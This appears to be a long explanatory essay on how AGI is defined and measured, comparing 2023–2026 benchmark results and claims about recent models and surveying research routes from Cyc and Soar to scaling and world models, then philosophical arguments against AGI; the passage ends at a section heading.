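In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, proposed what such a set should contain. Shane Legg co-authored both papers. They divided human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and outsiders should check the results.

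The result is a profile rather than a single score. A system might outperform 95% of the sample at reasoning but only 20% at learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to struggle with some real-world tasks, because it falls below the human median in at least one faculty. This comparison is easier than the 2023 one with skilled adults but stricter about breadth, since a weakness in any of the ten faculties shows up. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI. They wrote that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no sample covers the full range of human ability. They also found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet complete a full profile.

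### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They set the pass mark at 100%, divided equally among ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

Each domain has smaller parts with fixed weights. On-the-spot reasoning consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), working out what other people believe (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%). The adaptation task is a card-sorting game in which the player hears only "right" or "wrong" and has to discover the sorting rule. GPT-5, the OpenAI model of August 2025, got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, so it scored 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7%. Adding up all ten domains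 gives the total:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
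| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on memory storage, meaning neither could reliably learn something in one conversation and use it days later. Engineers work around this by feeding a model long records of earlier work each time it starts. Hendrycks and colleagues called such workarounds "capability contortions" and argued that they would fail on tasks that build up weeks of context.

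A total can hide a gap like this. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommended reporting the scores for all ten domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises adding the scores, because a high score in one domain can then make up for a zero in another. One alternative is a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the large difference between them.

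The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues explained that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than having a degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, although that score is supposed to represent them.

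### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued that AGI already existed (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They pointed out that people judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and proposed judging machines in the same way. They also argued that an AGI need not know everything or avoid all mistakes, because no human does.

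Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, according to an account of the article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues concluded that leading language models had reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any humans reach it. The evidence for the first tier includes a Turing test by other researchers at San Diego, in which participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

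Chen and colleagues answered several objections by comparing models with people. They replied to the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They also argued that models don't need bodies to be intelligent, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Nor do models need to set their own goals, they argued, because people would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it had no goals of its own. Their standard is therefore far from OpenAI's, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous", because an oracle that waits for questions is not.

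Philosophers discussed the article in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues defined AGI by what humans can do, but called it human-centred bias to expect physical abilities. They could have avoided the inconsistency by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did. Tim Maudlin objected that intelligence cannot consist of good output, because a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test and nobody would call the table intelligent. He compared judging intelligence by output to judging fruit by sight, which works until the shopper learns that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

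Maudlin's objection counts against calling such a system intelligent in the way a person is. It matters less if AGI means competence, because a machine that could do nearly any mental work would affect the world in much the same way whether or not it understood anything.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus questioned the competence too, arguing that Chen and colleagues had mistaken high scores on known tests for flexibility in new situations. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles a test, and the models may then fail when conditions change slightly. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often gave the same ratings, so a test that checked only the ratings would have missed how they differed when the evidence was thin or mixed. In those cases, people tended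 to hold back and the models tended to answer confidently.

Some of their evidence has dated quickly. They wrote that language models struggled with long chains of reasoning, and that the models' mathematical successes came mostly from recombining known techniques. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said an unreleased model had produced it. A discovery on that scale would also cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' assumption that machines had yet to reach the superhuman tier. The point about reliability has lasted better, because a system can make a great discovery and still make mistakes on an ordinary invoice.

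### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled, but said that for him personally, "I do think we're there". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

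Huang gave no definition. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he had used one in March, when he declared AGI on a podcast. It was the ability to create a $1 billion company. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that the idea of Astra building such a company was "a hypothetical" until somebody did it. Huang also had an interest in the answer, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a good reason to look for evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make the claim false.

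Brockman had promoted Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzle tests that Chollet began. The test puts a model in a game-like environment without instructions, where it has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

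The difference came from the software around the model. On the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, like someone solving a puzzle who loses their train of thought every few minutes and starts again from a page of notes. The adapted setup, made for OpenAI's models, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Willison noted that it was also cheaper to run, at $19,000 against $26,000.

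Either score can be the right one to use. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit the drawback that a person given a calculator would then seem more intelligent. Comparisons between models should use the same setup. Early coverage set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the lower figure came from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained in a correction to the outlet's own reporting that the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

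ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence, adapting to new problems. He was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not.

A week after the release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. The society, which is linked to the annual AGI conference, mainly found that no test is generally accepted, though there was strong evidence on some of them. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Turing test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had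 tested Astra directly on several other proposed abilities. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different machines. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

Financial markets offer indirect evidence that does not depend on a definition of AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that if investors expected AGI to make the economy grow much faster, interest rates after inflation should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Those rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, but Halperin attributed only part of this to spending on AI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds had on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors were apparently not expecting explosive growth.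 But they could be wrong, and a machine could match a well-educated adult without immediately transforming the economy.

### Judging the newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Three kinds of result help to judge them.

ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The perfect score again came from an adapted setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

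The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate from a person.

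The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often people judge an AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

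Applying the definitions to these figures gives different answers:

| Definition | Evidence | Is it AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nature* comment: expert-level ability in many fields | Weaker models had already reached this tier by February 2026 | Yes |
| Emerging AGI (Level 1) | ChatGPT reached this level in 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | As good as professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects | No |
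| Competent AGI (Level 2) | Very strong at software, less so at freelance projects; no standard set of tasks | No verdict |
| Ten cognitive faculties | Good tests missing for several faculties | No verdict |
| Hendrycks score of 100% | GPT-5's 57% is too old to apply | No verdict |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | 70–79% or 98–100% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup | No verdict |

AGI has most clearly not been built under the charter's definition, which requires a machine to beat people at most valuable work. Fable 5.2 equals or beats them on fewer than half of these projects. The projects are not a fair sample of the economy, but they are all remote jobs, which should suit an AI. Including care work or plumbing would lower its score.

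It is harder to say whether models have reached Competent AGI. A worker exactly as good as the original professionals would equal or beat them at least half the time, so 41.3% is not far short. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. But Competent AGI covers most cognitive tasks, and these tests leave out many of them.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a model is AGI under Chollet's definition, because nobody knows how much useful practice the model got from its training.

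Some of these answers have changed quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applied a similar range of definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim that AGI had arrived. The economic definitions were inconclusive because there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers. Under the skill-acquisition approach, AGI had not arrived. At that time, the best competition entry on an earlier ARC test had solved 24% of the private puzzles. The Remote Labor Index now supplies some of the missing economic evidence, which so far suggests that AGI has not arrived, and low ARC scores no longer count against the leading models.

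### Has anyone moved the threshold?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard each time a machine meets it. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic. Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, but when Huang made his announcement, Marcus turned instead to a ten-task list from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

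The charge is partly right. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. The later list includes an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could write. But Marcus and Brundage published it at the end of 2024, long before Astra existed, so they did not design it to exclude that model.

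The Turing test is weaker evidence for the charge of moving the threshold, which means promising that a test will settle the question and then refusing to accept the result. Critics had argued for decades that a machine could pass by fooling people, so they were not changing their minds when language models passed. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles with harder ones as models mastered them, but it also warned that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI.

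The standard for physical skill in AGI has fallen. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. Gubrud's 1997 definition also covered industrial and military work. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both leave physical skills out. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably chose to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors, but a machine could meet their standard without being able to do the physical tasks Minsky predicted.

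Quattrociocchi and colleagues blame commercial interests for other changes to the definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence, and that some people later redefined it as success on benchmarks or as economically useful work. The history of the economic definition doesn't fit this account well, because Gubrud was already defining AGI partly by the work it could do. His definition required it to do almost all such work, while the definition in OpenAI's charter requires most.

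Companies have not clearly lowered their written definitions. OpenAI's charter has kept the same wording since at least March 2019, and the company's own models still don't meet its definition, judging by the Remote Labor Index. Google DeepMind's researchers defined levels of AGI that placed their own company's models at the lowest level in 2023. Executives lower the standard more in what they say when a product comes out. Brockman announced an AGI era without applying the charter's test, and Huang dropped even his March requirement of a billion-dollar company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term".

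## By what routes have researchers tried to build AGI?

Some researchers have tried to build AGI by writing knowledge and rules of thought by hand, and others have looked for a version of AIXI that a computer can run. The leading models of 2026 were very large neural networks trained on text and then on tasks. A smaller group, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, thinks that machines must first learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from video.

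### Writing the knowledge by hand

Douglas Lenat concluded from programs such as Eurisko that machines stopped producing new ideas because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down in formal logic. In one demonstration, a user searched a picture library for a happy person, and Cyc found a photograph whose caption described a man watching his daughter take her first steps but didn't mention happiness. It made the match by combining statements its staff had typed in, roughly that parents love their children and that people are happy when those they love achieve something.

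Lenat estimated in 1986 that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. He expected it to know enough by the mid-1990s to learn mainly by reading, but it never reached that point. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that Cyc had grown to about 30 million statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc found paying customers, but people still had to supply most of its knowledge.

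Other researchers have built cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for a mind, including its memories and its procedure for choosing actions, to which builders add knowledge. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began one called Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, and Newell hoped that a single architecture could explain all human thinking.

Suppose Soar controls a robot that has a tap, a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug, and has to get exactly one litre into the small jug. It would work like this:

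1. **Input.** The camera adds facts to Soar's working memory, in this case that both jugs are empty.
2. **Proposal.** Soar compares the facts with all its if-then rules at once. The rule "if a jug is not full, propose filling it" matches twice, which gives two possible actions.
3. **Choice.** Other rules can express a preference between actions. None applies here, so Soar has a tie, which its designers call an impasse.
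4. **Subgoal.** Soar makes breaking the tie a goal in its own right and imagines the consequences of each action. If it fills the small jug first, it can finish in four moves: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill it again, and pour until the large one is full. The large jug has room for only two more litres, so one litre stays behind. Starting with the large jug takes at least six moves.
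5. **Learning.** Soar stores the result as a new rule, which prefers filling the small jug whenever it has this goal and both jugs are empty. Next time it will not need to search.
6. **Action.** Soar tells the robot's arm to fill the small jug, and the cycle starts again with a new camera image.

In a 1997 military exercise, a Soar program flew 722 simulated aircraft sorties in 48 hours, using more than 5,000 rules about air combat that programmers had written. The same program could not have run a hotel reception desk without thousands of new rules. The learning in step 5 mostly makes Soar faster at problems it could already solve.

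Pei Wang built his system, NARS, around his definition of intelligence as coping with too little knowledge and time. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes that Wang regards a definition as the "cornerstone of a research paradigm". NARS gives every belief a frequency and a confidence. If it has seen nine swans and eight were white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 8/9 and a confidence of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. After 99 swans, the confidence would be 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief. NARS also works on its highest-priority tasks and beliefs first, which lets it give a rough answer quickly and improve it later. Wang's students have used it for small robots and for monitoring street cameras, but it has shown far less range than a language model.

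Ben Goertzel thought no single method would be enough to build AGI. His OpenCog, which became an open project in 2008, kept all its knowledge in one large network. Programs for logical reasoning, evolving new procedures and directing attention all worked on that network, so one could help when another got stuck. OpenCog went on to control virtual dogs and some of the software in the humanoid robot Sophia. Goertzel and his colleagues then redesigned it as Hyperon, with a new programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and rewrite themselves. They released an early version in 2024. Goertzel had given a talk in 2006 entitled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He could argue that the necessary effort was never made, since his projects never had the money that large companies later spent on language models. But OpenCog also never had a small success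 that persuaded investors to fund a bigger one.

### Shrinking AIXI

AIXI needs no hand-written knowledge, but no computer can run it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and three colleagues replaced its two impossible steps with feasible ones.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but Veness and colleagues considered only prediction trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent ones. A simple tree might predict a 0 after every 1. There are 677 tree shapes up to four bits deep and 458,330 up to five, and the number roughly squares with each extra level. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all of them, giving simple trees more weight. The computation for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth, so Veness and colleagues could use trees up to 96 levels deep.

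AIXI also works through every possible future. The approximation instead samples a limited number of futures at random, taking more samples for the actions that have looked best so far. Go programs of the time chose their moves in a similar way.

Veness and colleagues tested one program on a set of small problems without telling it the rules of any of them. The problems included finding cheese in a tiny maze, noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeated rock after winning with it. With enough practice, the program came close to the best possible play on most of them. The largest problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the player received only a 16-bit description of its immediate surroundings. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power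 pill, which makes them harmless.

This is real generality on a very small scale. The prediction trees limited further progress. They are good at spotting patterns in a few dozen recent bits, but a single photograph has millions of bits, and the important pattern may be a face that appears in a different place each time. Veness and his co-author David Silver later worked at DeepMind on a program that used a neural network instead of prediction trees. In 2015 it learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and did about as well overall as a professional games tester.

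### Learning at scale

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first and was satisfying to do, but simpler programs that relied on search and learning overtook these systems as computers became cheaper. Sutton advised researchers to stop building in what people know and to work on methods that keep improving with more computing power.

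Companies followed this advice in three stages.

In pretraining, a neural network reads a passage and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one, so a probability of 1/8 gives a penalty of 3 and a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this across trillions of words. Reasoning can improve these predictions. For example, working out who committed the crime helps in predicting the end of a detective story.

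Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's average penalty for poor next-word predictions falls along a smooth curve as the network grows. With enough data, ten times as many parameters reduced the penalty by about 16%. Companies could therefore estimate how much a bigger model would improve before paying to build it. No theory of cognitive architecture had made such estimates possible. The curve could not be used to predict which abilities would appear. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year with 175 billion parameters, could translate or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without having been trained specifically for either.

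**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers.** Suppose a pretrained model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and a program finds that two are right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. In a simplified version of the method, the gap between an attempt's score and this average sets how strongly training adjusts the model. Training makes each step of the right attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each step of the wrong ones less likely, with a strength of 0.25. No human has to show the model how to solve the problem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its working. OpenAI had built similar reasoning models, including o1 and o3, on top of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's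 *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

**Agents.** Engineers put the model in a loop in which it can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. They train it on whole jobs in simulated workplaces. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the pseudonymous invertedpassion, describes how data companies make these simulations. For a cross-border company buyout, they would hire someone who does such deals to assemble the documents and spreadsheets and write the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these simulations, and the industry that makes them is worth about $10 billion.

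Training language models on text overtook hand-built knowledge mainly because people had already written trillions of words for other reasons. Cyc's staff had to translate common sense into logic one statement at a time, while a language model could learn much of it from novels and repair manuals. Language models overtook the AIXI approximations because pretraining gives them knowledge they can apply to a new problem, whereas the program by Veness and colleagues started every game with no prior knowledge.

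Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that scale has been very successful at covering many tasks but argues that it produces only "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk points out that a large network cannot change its own structure to suit a problem, so one with 70 billion parameters does not become a decision tree when a decision tree would work better. An agent can get round this by writing and running a decision-tree program, as a human statistician would. Kriuk also objects that people now have to put more into these systems than before, by choosing data, setting objectives and designing tests, and this is harder to answer. The expert who writes the buyout exercise is doing a job a little like that of Cyc's staff. One difference is that the expert describes a good result and leaves the model to discover how to achieve it.

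Sutton does not think language models fully support the argument of his essay, "The Bitter Lesson". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn from what people have written and have no goal in the world to check their predictions against. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies some of what he says is missing, but engineers still choose the tasks, and most models stop learning once people start using them.

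### Learning how the world works

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees with Sutton that machines should learn, but thinks they are learning from the wrong material. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child also knows how physical objects behave, for example that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

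He has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, a 100-word answer stays on course with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 words, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. The calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake, and agents can test their work, which helps explain how they now finish some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

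LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change and what each possible action would do. His designs turn images into compressed descriptions and predict the next description rather than every pixel, since nobody can predict details such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released an example called V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To move an object, the system compares the current camera image with a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcomes of many short sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose outcome is closest to the picture, makes the first movement and plans again. In laboratories where it had not trained, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The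 tasks were short, and people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues described Dreamer in *Nature* in 2025. It practises inside its own world model and was the first program to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in for several minutes. In March 2026 LeCun and colleagues published LeWorldModel, which has only about 15 million parameters and learns simple simulated control tasks in a few hours on one graphics chip. LeCun had by then left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion that month.

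These results are good evidence that world models help machines plan physical actions, but weak evidence that language models cannot lead to AGI, because no world model yet comes near language models in breadth. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years, so by 2030 at the latest. The two approaches can be combined, for example by giving a language model a world model to use when it directs a robot.

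### Automating the research itself

The largest AI companies now hope that their agents will do much of the remaining work towards AGI, whatever method turns out to be best. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

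By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own. This ratio measures effort rather than results. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Hardly any of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI's figures from November measure success without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them:

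| Type of task | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August–October) |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' ability may have grown by more or less than this. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with forecasts based on benchmarks. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41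 times what Google saw.

Even complete success at such tasks might speed up research less than one would expect. If agents instantly did half the work of a project and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take half as long. If agents did 90%, it would still take a tenth as long, with people as the bottleneck. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this to happen. He thinks AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, while humans do the hard-to-specify work in between. He cites software engineering as a precedent, because AI now writes nearly all the code in many teams, but those teams release products only moderately faster. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck, along with computing power.

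Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own work in October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the process, but people were still involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have had later evidence, or he may have been counting help with parts of the work, which the report did not treat as overall acceleration.

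The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's research and estimated that its models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. As invertedpassion notes, Anthropic withheld some of the data from publication and was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to want the progress to look fast.

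*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. So each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could be the same benefit from reasoning training, arriving later. If Anthropic's agents caused the speed-up, progress should accelerate again as the agents get better, whereas if reasoning training caused it, progress should hold steady at the new rate.

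## Do any arguments show that AGI is impossible?

The people who took these routes all assumed that some machine could reach AGI, but some philosophers and scientists have argued that no computer can. Hubert Dreyfus, J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose, Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith and Iris van Rooij argued, on different grounds, that people can do things that computers can't, or that nobody could feasibly build a computer to do. A machine that did those things would count against their arguments, so the mathematical proofs and long software projects of 2026 are relevant. John Searle argued that a computer could do everything a person does and still understand nothing, which no achievement by a machine can test.

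Rapaport (2022) holds in *Will AI Succeed?* that whether a computer can reproduce a mental ability is a mathematical question, so only a mathematical proof could show that it can't. Turing proved, for example, that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever. Rapaport found no proof about thinking that was as widely accepted.

### Dreyfus: skill without rules

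Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent most of his career at Berkeley, began criticising AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded the criticism in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people deal with the world mainly through practised skill and only occasionally by reasoning about it. The argument is roughly this:

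1. Skilled people act mostly on know-how that they have built up by living in a body among other people.
2. Nobody can turn this know-how into a complete set of rules and facts, because it takes more know-how to tell when a rule applies.
3. A computer can act only on explicit rules and facts.
4. So no computer can match human skill.

A programmer writing rules for how far to stand from a colleague in conversation could start with "about a metre" and add exceptions for noisy rooms, crowded lifts and heavy colds. The program would then need rules for what counts as noisy, and for what to do in a crowded lift with a colleague who has a cold. People handle these cases without having learned any rule.

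In 1965 Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old had beaten a well-known chess program, but two years later a newer program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus himself. He was probably right about how people play, since a master often sees a strong move at a glance. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through possible moves, so a machine can sometimes match a human skill using a quite different method.

The claim that computers need explicit rules and facts fits Cyc and Soar well, but not neural networks. The explicit rules a network follows are for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody writes any about where to stand during a conversation. The network stores what it has learned about conversation in billions of parameters that even its engineers can barely interpret.

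In a 1988 essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart traced two rival visions of AI back to the early 1950s, one of computers manipulating symbols that represent the world and one of computers modelling the brain. They were more hopeful about the second but raised a new doubt about it. A network could generalise from its examples in countless ways, and to generalise as people do, it might require human needs and emotions, and a body that can move and get hurt.

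Four years later Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense, because it had begun with impressive small successes and then failed for decades to extend them. Cyc's later history supports this criticism as it applies to hand-written knowledge. In 2007 Dreyfus said "I figure I won and it's over", according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. But calling a programme degenerating is a judgement on its record, and Lakatos allowed that such a programme could recover. Most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks by the early 1970s, but the approach later recovered.

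If Dreyfus's original argument is sound, nobody can write an AGI by hand. Only the later doubt, about systems without bodies, applies to systems that learn, and the evidence so far suggests that lacking a body is not an absolute barrier. Language models have no bodies, but they learn from text by people who do, and they pick up much of the human sense of which things are alike. They now finish long software projects, and V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm mostly from video. The doubt may still help explain why capable models make mistakes no person would make.

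### Lucas and Penrose: the Gödel argument

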